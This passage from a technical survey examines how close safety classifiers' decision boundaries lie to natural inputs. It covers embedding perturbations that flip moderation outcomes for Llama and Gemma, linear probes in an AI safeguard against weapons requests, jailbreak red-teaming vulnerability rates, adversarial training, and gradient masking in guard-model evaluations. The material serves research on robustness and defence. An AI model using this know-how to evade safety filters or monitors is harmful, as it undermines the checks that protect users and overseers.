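Before a language model processes a token, it replaces the token with an embedding, a list of typically a thousand or more numbers. Typed text can produce only about 100,000 different embeddings, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each embedding sits in a cell made up of all the points closer to it than to any other token's embedding. A change that stays inside the cell alters the model's input but leaves the nearest token the same.

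*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses such changes as a defence. The method starts with the embeddings of a prompt and has the model write a reply. OpenAI's moderation service scores the reply from 0 to 1 on 13 kinds of harm, and the method takes the highest score. It then makes small random changes to the embeddings, uses the new scores to estimate which direction lowers the highest score, and moves the embeddings a short way in that direction.

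The moderation service flagged 218 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 2,000 harmful prompts written to get past safety training. After the adjustment, which took one step on average, it flagged none. For Gemma 3 1B, the number of flagged replies fell from 278 to 59. In every case, the altered embeddings still decoded to the original words.

So for many of these prompts, the boundary between a flagged and an unflagged reply is very close in embedding space. That boundary depends on both the language model and the moderation service, which means the experiment doesn't measure how close a text classifier's own boundary lies to its inputs. The changes stayed inside the cells partly because the method limits the length of each step and the angle between the new embeddings and the old ones.

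The direction of the change seems to matter, as it does for images. A defence that adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings and takes a vote left 199 of Llama's 218 replies flagged. The comparison is rough because the paper does not match the noise and the directed changes in size.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to make safe replies harmful by moving the embeddings the opposite way, and failed. They suggest that safety training surrounds refusals with a broad region in which most small changes still lead to a refusal. However, they give no figures for this test, and they note that safe replies already scored so low that random changes gave the search no useful signal. A search without a signal can fail even if the boundary is close, just as gradient masking can make an image classifier look robust. The distance from a refused prompt to the boundary therefore remains unknown.

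A prompt can be close to the decision boundary in embedding space even if changing its words can't easily move it across. Suppose a prompt's embeddings are 0.2 from the boundary, and each token is at least 1.0 from its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. An attacker who can supply embeddings directly needs a budget of 0.2. One who can only substitute tokens has to move by at least 1.0, and none of the available substitutions may lead across the nearby part of the boundary. At any embedding budget, substitutions can therefore succeed at most as often as continuous changes, and they never succeed when the budget is below the smallest gap between tokens. Attack success could saturate at a very small embedding budget and still rise slowly with the number of token edits.

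People who run an open model on their own computers can supply any embeddings, but they can also switch off a separate filter. For a service that accepts only text, a continuous attack gives a lower bound on how far a text attack must move the embeddings, but only if the continuous attack has found the shortest change that evades the filter.

### The exact distance for a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use one in Anthropic's safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its simplest form, the probe computes a score z = w·h + b from an activation vector h, then converts the score into a probability of harm. If the probability threshold is 0.5,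 the decision boundary is the flat surface where z = 0.

As with a linear image filter, the shortest change runs straight along w, so the boundary distance is

|w·h + b| / ‖w‖.

Here the formula is exact for a component of a real safeguard.

Suppose a probe on four activations has w = (2, −1, 2, 0) and b = −1. For h = (3, 1, 1, 5), the score is 6 − 1 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 6. The length of w is 3, so h is 6/3 = 2 from the boundary. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is about (−1.33, 0.67, −1.33, 0). The fourth activation doesn't change because its weight is 0.

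Whether 2 is a small distance depends on how much natural activations vary. If we multiplied every activation by 10 and divided w by 10, the probe would give the same labels but the distance would be 20. We can remove this dependence on scale by dividing the score by its standard deviation over natural inputs, √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The boundary in the example is four standard deviations away if the standard deviation of activations along w is 0.5, but half a standard deviation away if it is 4.

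Kezins and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers based on three language models, each with a linear final layer, and recorded the activations that 10,000 harmful prompts produced just before that layer. They fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution was on the harmful side of the boundary. At the thresholds that best balanced false positives and false negatives, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT.

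The BERT result uses a single Gaussian, so we can convert it into a distance. A share of 55% means the average harmful activation is only 0.13 standard deviations past the boundary. Lowering the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the share to 100% after rounding, which implies a distance of at least 2.6 standard deviations. The lower threshold also reduced the classifier's accuracy on a balanced test set from 90% to 70.5%, because it put many harmless prompts on the wrong side of the boundary.

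These distances describe the fitted Gaussian, which may not match the real activations well. At the threshold of 0.48, BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful test prompts, far more than expected from the 55% figure.

In the same study, Kezins and colleagues draw boxes around the harmful activations and check whether every point inside would be labelled "harmful". For a linear layer, they only need to check the corner with the lowest score. All the boxes failed, but this is weak evidence about how far the decision boundary lies from natural inputs. Some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes had scores as low as 0.002, so a single box around all of them was certain to fail. The lowest-scoring corner may also be far from any activation that a real prompt produces, and they cannot convert it back into text.

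### Which activations can a text produce?

The formula for a probe allows the activations to move in any direction. An attacker can move an image off the data manifold by editing pixels, but an attacker who types text can make the corresponding move in activation space only if some text produces it. The nearest point on a probe's boundary may not correspond to any text.

A single word might move the activations a long way. If we knew that one edit could change the score by at most 1.5, a prompt with a score of 6 would need at least four edits to reach a boundary at 0. Without such a limit, we can't convert an activation distance into an edit budget, because changing one word could be enough to cross a boundary four standard deviations away.

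In *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), part of the restriction is known. One version of this prompt filter applies a linear classifier to a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that summarises the whole prompt. The filter scales every embedding to length 1, so all prompts lie on a sphere, but the shortest path to the flat boundary leaves the sphere. If a prompt's embedding extends 0.3 along the direction of w and the boundary crosses that direction at 0.1, the straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.2. The nearest boundary point on the sphere is 0.204 away, so staying on the sphere adds only 2% to the distance. The more important unknown is which points on the sphere correspond to texts.

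Many probes also read more than one token. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token does not trigger an alarm. For an average score z̄, the shortest change to all 16 tokens' activations together has length

√16 · |z̄| / ‖w‖,

which is four times the distance for a single token with the same score. The deployed version uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the factor differs. In both cases, an attacker would have to keep the average low throughout the conversation. The activations also belong to the model that writes the reply, so a change that lowers the probe's score may make the reply less useful.

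### Attack cost in hours and attempts

Anthropic's papers on its text safeguards measure robustness by the effort spent attacking them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people authorised by the company tried to defeat the system. For the newer safeguard, red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers that met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answers.

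| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last row describes the production system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found the one vulnerability after 30 hours. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, while the full system refuses only 0.05%. Because the probe's threshold is low, its boundary lies further from harmful exchanges than it would if the probe made the final decision.

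The ranking of the systems is less certain than it looks in the table. If the production system were as vulnerable as the one in the first row, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would uncover one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate in the third row, they would uncover one or none almost half the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but people build on what they have already tried. The questions and the payments to red-teamers also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found strategies that worked across the questions against the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

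Hours and attempts measure search effort and don't limit how far the text may move. A search could take thirty hours even if the boundary lies only a few words from many harmful prompts, because so many texts are within a few words of each prompt. It could also take that long because only a complete rewrite can cross the boundary.

The red-teamers' task was also harder than changing a label, because the model still had to give a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two strategies that had worked against older classifiers on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An image attacker, by comparison, can shift pixels by two brightness steps and the picture looks the same. For text, the loss of useful content may be a better measure of attack budget than the number of edits, but two strategies are too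 few to plot attack success against that loss.

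## Can training move the boundary away from the data?

Ordinary training leaves the decision boundary within a few brightness steps of nearly every photograph. In standard image datasets, differently labelled images are far enough apart for the boundary to lie much farther from them, which suggests that the closeness comes from how the network learns. Some training methods do move the boundary farther away. Networks trained this way withstand larger attack budgets, but they are less accurate on ordinary images, and much of the extra distance gained on training images doesn't carry over to new ones.

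### Room between the classes

Yang and colleagues, who measured the gaps between classes of training images, found gaps just as large between test images and training images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, every test image is at least 0.220 from the nearest training image of another class, about seven times the usual L-infinity budget of 0.031. They proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

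The proof is short for a filter with two labels. Suppose every harmful picture is at least 2r from every harmless one. Give each picture x the score

f(x) = (distance to the nearest harmless picture − distance to the nearest harmful picture) / 2r,

and block it if the score is positive. A harmful picture is at distance 0 from the nearest harmful picture, which is itself, so its score is at least 1. A change of size ‖δ‖ alters each of the two distances by at most ‖δ‖, so it alters the score by at most ‖δ‖/r. The label therefore stays the same for any change smaller than r. With the smallest gap between CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, and an attack with a budget of 0.031 could lower a score of 1 only to 0.71.

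The formula requires the distance to every harmful and harmless picture that could occur. The proof therefore shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from 50,000 examples.

### A tighter limit from blended images

Half the smallest gap overstates the room around an image if an unrecognisable picture lies closer. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) searched for such pictures by taking the 3,072 nearest images of another class for each CIFAR-10 training image and finding the weighted average of them that came closest to the original.

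Half the smallest L2 gap on CIFAR-10 is 1.375, but the closest blend was only 0.578 from its original. Most of the close blends looked like very blurred versions of the original, with no recognisable object. Training a network to call such a blur a "truck" means training it on a wrong label, so Kienitz and colleagues treat 0.578 as the largest sensible L2 budget for training on this dataset. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is just within this limit. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes beyond it, because changing only 340 of the 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 already gives an L2 change of 0.578.

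A few unusual images set this limit. Kienitz and colleagues compared each of the 50,000 images with the nine other classes, and only 132 of the 450,000 resulting distances were below 1.375. Those 132 blends belong to at most 0.3% of the images, so they can't explain why ordinary networks fail on nearly all images at 8/255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, no blend came closer than half the smallest gap.

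The evidence that training on the blends does harm is also mixed. When Kienitz and colleagues added thousands of blends to the training data with the originals' labels, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose from 52% to 60% on images with Gaussian noise.

### Disputed harm labels

Yang and colleagues found that even SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, contains a picture that appears twice with different labels, and they had to leave it out to get a gap above zero between classes. Such conflicts may be much more common with harm labels.

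Disputed labels are a bigger problem than small visual differences, because a single picture labelled both ways reduces the gap between the two classes to zero. Small visual differences can still leave a large gap. If swapping a harmless badge for a hate symbol changes even one pixel value by half its range, the two pictures are 0.5 apart in the L-infinity norm, about sixteen times a budget of 8/255.

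UnsafeBench leaves out the pictures its creators could not judge, which probably makes the dataset look better separated than the pictures a working filter receives. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between classes on a harm dataset. Yang and colleagues warn that the focus on curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security".

Disputed labels also limit robust training. If two pictures with opposite labels are less than 2ε apart, a network cannot keep the boundary at least ε away from both. Croce and colleagues' robust NSFW encoder avoided this problem because its adversarial training required no harm labels.

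### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the network's average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where y is the correct label of image x. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, credits this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues.

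At each training step, an attack such as projected gradient descent first searches around each image for the change that most increases the loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. Because this changes the network, the next step needs a new search. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, put the computation at about nine times that of ordinary training.

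The linear filter from earlier shows why this moves the boundary. An attacker with an L-infinity budget ε can lower a blocked picture's score by ε‖w‖₁, so its worst-case score is

f(x) − ε‖w‖₁ = ‖w‖₁ · (r(x) − ε),

where r(x) is its boundary distance. This is positive only if the boundary is more than ε away.

The picture that scores 500 on the filter with 150,528 weights of +1 or −1 has a boundary distance of 0.0033, and its worst-case score at ε = 0.01 is −1,005. Ordinary training can reduce the loss on this picture by doubling all the weights and the constant b, which raises the score to 1,000 but leaves the boundary in place. Adversarial training computes the loss from the worst-case score, which the same doubling lowers to −2,010, so the loss increases. To reduce it, training has to move the boundary or make the filter less confident. This may be why adversarially trained networks tend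 to give correct labels lower probabilities.

Once the boundary is more than ε away, doubling the weights reduces the loss again, so training pushes the boundary away less strongly. This could explain the bends that Risse and colleagues found near the training budget in two of their curves.

For a deep network, the attack used in training may miss the input change that raises the loss most. Training can then reduce the loss by making the attack fail instead of moving the boundary, which is a form of gradient masking. Talluri cites evidence that this happens with some settings even in TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on the original and altered images.

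*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured how the boundary moved after controlled changes to the training images. Boundaries were very sensitive to small changes, and altering the images by a few brightness steps could reshape them. The paper argues that adversarial training exploits this sensitivity.

### Training images and new images

Yang and colleagues compared robust accuracy on training and test images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for an L-infinity budget of 0.031 and a ten-step attack. For each test image, they also searched within the budget for the largest change in the network's outputs per unit of change in the image. The slope is the average of the largest values they found.

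| Training method | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

Judging by this attack, adversarial training moved the boundary more than 0.031 away from 93.5% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. So training can move the boundary away from the images it uses, but keeping it away from new images is harder. In ordinary networks, by contrast, Mickisch and colleagues found about the same boundary distances for training and test images.

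Dropout made the TRADES network less robust on training images and more robust on test images, which suggests that it reduced overfitting. Dropout didn't help plain adversarial training, whose robust accuracy on test images fell from 43.5% to 43.1%.

Adversarial training also made the outputs change sixteen times more slowly as the input changed, but a low slope alone does not mean that the boundary is far away. On Restricted ImageNet, one TRADES network had seven times the slope of the adversarially trained network, but its robust accuracy was close, at 79.9% compared with 82.3%.

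More training data may help close the gap between training images and new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the amount of data is very important for robust classification. The CIFAR-10 network that held the record until mid-2024 was trained on 500 million artificial images, ten thousand times the size of the original training set.

### Current records

RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 results at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 have changed. The first three rows come from a late-2020 version of RobustBench.

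| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best in November 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best before MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The last row was still the record when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the ranking in July 2026. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the record was 62.1% robust accuracy with 78.8% ordinary accuracy. On both datasets, attacks within the budget fool the best network on about a fifth of the images it otherwise labels correctly.

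Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies networks after adversarial training. If a value entering an activation function is close to its average over the training set, the method replaces it with that average. This blocks small variations that an attacker could use and leaves larger ones unchanged.

The modification raised robust accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. Part of this gain may come from gradient masking, because the replaced values have a gradient of zero. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces this risk, but the earlier results of 73.7% and 59.6% are safer estimates.

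Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. Stalder and colleagues have since reported 74.3% on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained network that also adds random noise to each image and filters it. The figure fell to 73.0% under a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the randomness, so the network is not clearly an improvement on those from 2024.

There should still be room for progress, since Prescott and colleagues estimated that the spread of CIFAR-10 images would allow robust accuracy above 93%. Stalder and colleagues cite a lower ceiling of about 90%, based on how well people label attacked images. Some of the images that people mislabel may no longer clearly show their original class.

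### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. How much accuracy the robust networks lose depends on which ordinary networks we compare them with. The table shows the accuracy of the most robust network and the best ordinary one, both without an attack. The last column shows how many percentage points less accurate robust networks are, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

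| Dataset and budget | Most robust network | Best ordinary network | Average gap, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

The best ordinary networks often have newer designs, so comparing robust networks with them overstates how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy. The last column is a fairer comparison, but it includes older and weaker defences. About half of its matches also use a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of an exact equivalent. The reduction seems to be shrinking, at least on ImageNet, where the average ordinary accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

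Even a small drop in a filter's accuracy can matter. If accuracy on harmless pictures fell from 99% to 94%, a service that screens a million harmless pictures a day would wrongly block 50,000 more.

Researchers disagree about whether training for robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack, and the features account of Ilyas and colleagues also predicts some loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in the constructed example overlap and that its attack budget is larger than those used on real images. They attribute the loss to current training methods.

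Both sides could be partly right. An accurate and robust classifier may exist but need far more data to learn than one that relies on non-robust features. Very large artificial training sets have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation, though the networks have also become larger and been trained for longer.

### Randomized smoothing

Records on RobustBench can fall when someone finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, instead proves that no attack within a certain L2 distance can succeed. It makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, the certified L2 radius is

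R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate distances from noise errors, with p as one minus the error rate. Their estimate was for the original classifier and assumed a flat boundary. For the vote, R is a guaranteed minimum whatever the boundary's shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case. If the picture moves by an L2 distance t, the winning label's share of the noisy copies can fall at most to

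Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

which is exactly what happens when the boundary is flat and the picture moves straight towards it. The winning label keeps its majority until this share reaches one half, at t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ is 0.25 and 95% of the noisy copies get the label "harmful", then R = 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. No L2 change shorter than 0.41 can alter the result of the vote. Doubling σ to 0.5 would double the radius if the share stayed at 95%, but noisier pictures are harder to label. If the share fell to 75%, the radius would shrink to 0.34.

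We have to estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.25, this certifies a radius of about 0.80, even if the boundary is much further away. Running the network 10,000 times for each picture would also take a lot of computation for a busy service.

As with edits to text, a certificate gives a lower bound on the boundary distance and an attack gives an upper bound. If the certificate for a picture is 0.41 and an attack on the same voting classifier changes the label at a distance of 0.90, the boundary distance is between 0.41 and 0.90.

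*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gets its certificates by limiting the network's slope instead of adding noise. Its networks' outputs change by at most the L2 length of the change to the image. The difference between two outputs can then change by at most √2 times that length, so if the top score leads the next by 1, the boundary is at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the image.

Adding noise without a vote or a certificate can make a network look more robust than it is. Stalder and colleagues trained and tested a small CIFAR-10 network with random noise, which raised its accuracy under a standard attack at about 8/255 from 0.2% to 25.5%. Accuracy was 12.0% when the attack averaged over many draws of the noise, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the noise disrupting the attack.

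### A later rise in attack success

Robust training shifts and stretches the attack-success curve, as it did for Paiton and colleagues' network, but success still approaches 100% at larger budgets. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. However a filter is trained, it has to give that grey picture one label, so either every harmful picture can get through or every harmless one can get blocked.

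How far training moves the boundary also depends on the norm used to measure the distance. A guarantee for L-infinity changes up to 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 0.031, because an attacker could put the entire change into a single pixel value. Conversely, a certified L2 radius of 0.41 covers L-infinity changes of up to 1.9 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image, but only about a quarter of a step on a 224 by 224 image.

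Networks often do better than these guarantees. Scionis and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained only against L-infinity changes, and it still labelled most images correctly under attack at the usual L2 budget. But robustness to one kind of change doesn't always carry over to others. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, accuracy was below random guessing, although some of the strengths may have been too great for any classifier to withstand. Stalder and colleagues also cite evidence that adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to kinds of change it wasn't trained on.

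## When does attack success fail to saturate at a small budget?

Attack success can saturate at a larger budget because robust training has moved the boundary farther from natural inputs. But measured success can also stay low, or keep rising past the budget where it should level off, while the boundary is still close. This happens because real attackers search imperfectly and often face limits other than ε, so the distance to the boundary doesn't determine their success rate.

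### Searches that miss a nearby boundary

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient-based searches failed on the three convolutional networks, and some images kept their correct label even when the size of the change had no limit. A working search would have succeeded on every image, because with no limit an attacker can replace an empty bubble with a filled one.

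Rounding can keep attack success from saturating at a small budget, as it did for defended CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein examined. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability the network assigns to wrong labels. These networks were often so confident that this probability was rounded to zero, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. On one network, this happened at the first step for all 1,000 ordinary images they tested.

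The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which corresponds to log-odds of about 103. Suppose a filter blocks a picture with log-odds of 110, and one brightness step in the worst direction changes the log-odds by 50. The boundary is only 2.2 steps away, but the computed gradient is exactly zero because 110 is above the limit of 103.

The ballot networks showed gradient masking even though nobody had tried to defend them against attack. Mahmood and colleagues believe that all earlier cases came from defences. A safety filter with ordinary training could therefore look robust just because it is very confident.

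Masking can also make attack success level off far below what a better attack would achieve. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) retested a defence that combines predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of an image. At a perturbation size of 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Under an attack adapted to the defence, it fell to 10.9% and 13.6%. Each figure comes from only 100 images, but the drops are far too large to be chance. The decision boundary was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attack.

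A poor search can also overstate the budget needed to reach any given success rate. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that a better search lowered the median L2 distance for a defended MNIST network from 3.24 to 1.15. With the older search, an attack would seem to need almost three times the necessary budget to reach 50% success.

Errors can also overstate an attack's success. In an earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues, this happened because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the mistake. The researchers now recommend saving the altered images and testing them with a separate program.

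### The standard checks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends several checks that can expose a failed search. A larger budget ε includes every change that a smaller one allows, so attack success should never fall as ε grows. With no limit on ε, success should reach 100%. An attacker who knows the gradients can always ignore them, so a search with gradients should do at least as well as one without. Once a search has run long enough, doubling the number of steps should make no difference.

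*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a model looks more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker. Such a result means the search for attacks was flawed, whatever the shape of the boundary.

Some claims about boundary distance are impossible regardless of what an attack search finds. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An accurate digit classifier therefore can't have a median boundary distance above 9.

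*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five warning signs of gradient masking. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks for all five in a network trained with a variant of adversarial training. The attack budget is 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| What a working search should show | Network's accuracy under attack |
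|---|---|
| Many steps do better than one | 43.7% after 20 steps, 76.3% after one |
| Access to the network helps | 43.7% with access, 59.2% with changes prepared on another network |
| An unlimited budget always succeeds | 0% at 255/255 |
| Random changes find no errors that gradients miss | No errors in 100 random changes per image |
| Larger budgets succeed more often | 43.7%, 10.7%, 0.5% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

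The network shows none of the warning signs, and attack success doesn't level off until around 32/255, which is good evidence that training moved the boundary. However, the random test was weak, since *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests trying 100,000 or more random changes.

The unlimited-budget check is harder to apply to a guard model that also reads text, such as Llama Guard 3 Vision, because the guard might flag some prompts whatever the picture. Chi and colleagues tested this guard at 255/255, a budget that allows the picture to be changed into any other. If a prompt that was still flagged at that budget passed with a plainly harmless picture, the search must have missed a change within its budget.

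Talluri concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

### Masking that passes the checks

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checks are neither necessary nor sufficient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside a network. The defence has none of the five warning signs, but a search that accounts for the noise showed that most of its apparent robustness came from masking.

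Researchers also disagree about how much results at large budgets show about robustness at smaller ones. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences that compress and reconstruct each image, argues that a model that consistently fails at large budgets is more likely to be genuinely robust at smaller ones. This inference can fail, as it did for the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested. Unlimited searches worked well enough on that defence to turn blank images into recognisable objects, but at 8/255 the standard search missed most of the changes that would have worked.

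In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's final layer with one built so that every input has a label-changing neighbour within the budget. The search from the defence's original evaluation found such a neighbour only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real network were weak evidence that no label change was nearby.

A search can also go wrong on only some inputs. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) give an example with one coordinate, which starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right quickly lowers the correct label's score, so the search goes right and stops at 2, where the classifier still gives the correct label. At −2 it would have given the wrong one, because the wrong label's score rises in that direction. In their tests, a search designed to avoid this problem lowered the measured robustness of six out of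 17 defended models by more than 2%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) accordingly treats masking as a matter of degree.

An attack search can do worse at a larger budget even when the published curve is smooth. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum-inspired models, reports that all 50 of its test cases passed four masking checks. But without correction, the search did worse at some larger budget in 5 of the 40 distinct cases. The paper's final curve avoids these drops by keeping the best change found at any smaller budget, which is legitimate because that change is still allowed at the larger one. The same correction would remove the drop in success against LLaVA-Guard that Shi and colleagues reported at their larger budget.

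### One change for many requests

In Shi and colleagues' August 2026 false-alarm study, an altered picture has to make the guard model reject requests that the attacker can't see in advance. The table shows results for Llama Guard 3 Vision on everyday pictures from the TextVQA collection. The last column shows how many of the failures at 8/255 disappeared when the budget doubled.

| Requests | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | Reduction in failures |
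|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | 98.4% | 98.9% | 31% |
| Generic questions about any picture | 76.8% | 77.6% | 3% |
| Realistic requests about the particular picture | 78.4% | 82.8% | 20% |

In the first row, success levels off because nearly every picture already has a label change within 8/255 for those requests.

In the second row, almost a quarter of the attempts fail, and doubling the budget hardly helps. Many of the remaining inputs may still lie within 16/255 of the boundary, because one change has to work for many requests. If a perfect attacker could tailor the change to each request, the same result would mean that most of these inputs lay farther away.

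The test used only 100 pictures from this collection, so the increase of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance.

A change shared across several requests can need a larger budget than a change for one request. Suppose a picture starts at (0, 0), one request is rejected when x is at least 1, and another is rejected when y is at least 1. Each boundary is at L2 distance 1, but the shortest change that gets both requests rejected is (1, 1), which has length √2. With ten requests whose boundaries are each at distance 1 in perpendicular directions, the shortest shared change has length √10, or about 3.2.

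There may be no single change that works for both requests. If the second request is rejected only when x is −1 or less, for example, no budget ε is large enough. Success on single requests could then reach 100% at a budget of 1 while success on both together stays at zero.

The search also affects where success levels off. At 8/255, four search methods had success rates between 40.4% and 76.8% on the same generic questions. The best method did better at 8/255 than any of the others did at 16/255. With the budget fixed at 16/255, its success on realistic requests rose from 38% to 85% as the researchers gave it more data. A better search could therefore probably exceed the plateau in the second row.

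### Changes that carry over to other models

An attacker without access to a filter may develop a change to an input on another model and hope that it transfers. Such changes almost never transferred between the four guard models that Shi and colleagues tested.

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain how transfer can be rare even if every model has a nearby boundary. They assume that a model learns an approximate shape G for the data manifold, and that its score is the product of two factors. One factor depends on which class is closer. The other is

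φ(x) = (r − d(x, G)) / (r + d(x, G)),

where d(x, G) is the distance from x to the learned shape and r is a fixed radius. Within r of the shape, φ is positive. Further away, it is negative and reverses the label.

Suppose two models both have r = 0.10. The first model's learned shape passes through a picture, and the second's passes 0.05 above it. Moving the picture up by 0.11 changes the first model's label but not the second's, because the picture is then only 0.06 from the second model's shape. An upward move must exceed 0.15 to change both labels, even though the second model's boundary is only 0.05 below the original picture.

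In this theory, a change that moves an input off the manifold can transfer even if the first model is inaccurate, and whether transferable changes exist depends on how sharply the manifold bends. Chen and Liu use these results to explain why transfer success is hard to improve. The theory shows that low transfer success doesn't imply that boundaries are far from natural inputs. It isn't evidence that real boundaries are close, because choosing a small r assumes that they are.

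### When a changed label is not enough

Mahmood and colleagues consider an attacker at a ballot printer who makes an empty bubble look marked to the counting machine. If the voter leaves the race blank, the attacker gains a vote. If the voter chooses the attacker's candidate, nothing changes. If the voter chooses someone else, the machine detects two marks and returns the ballot, so the voter can ask for a new one.

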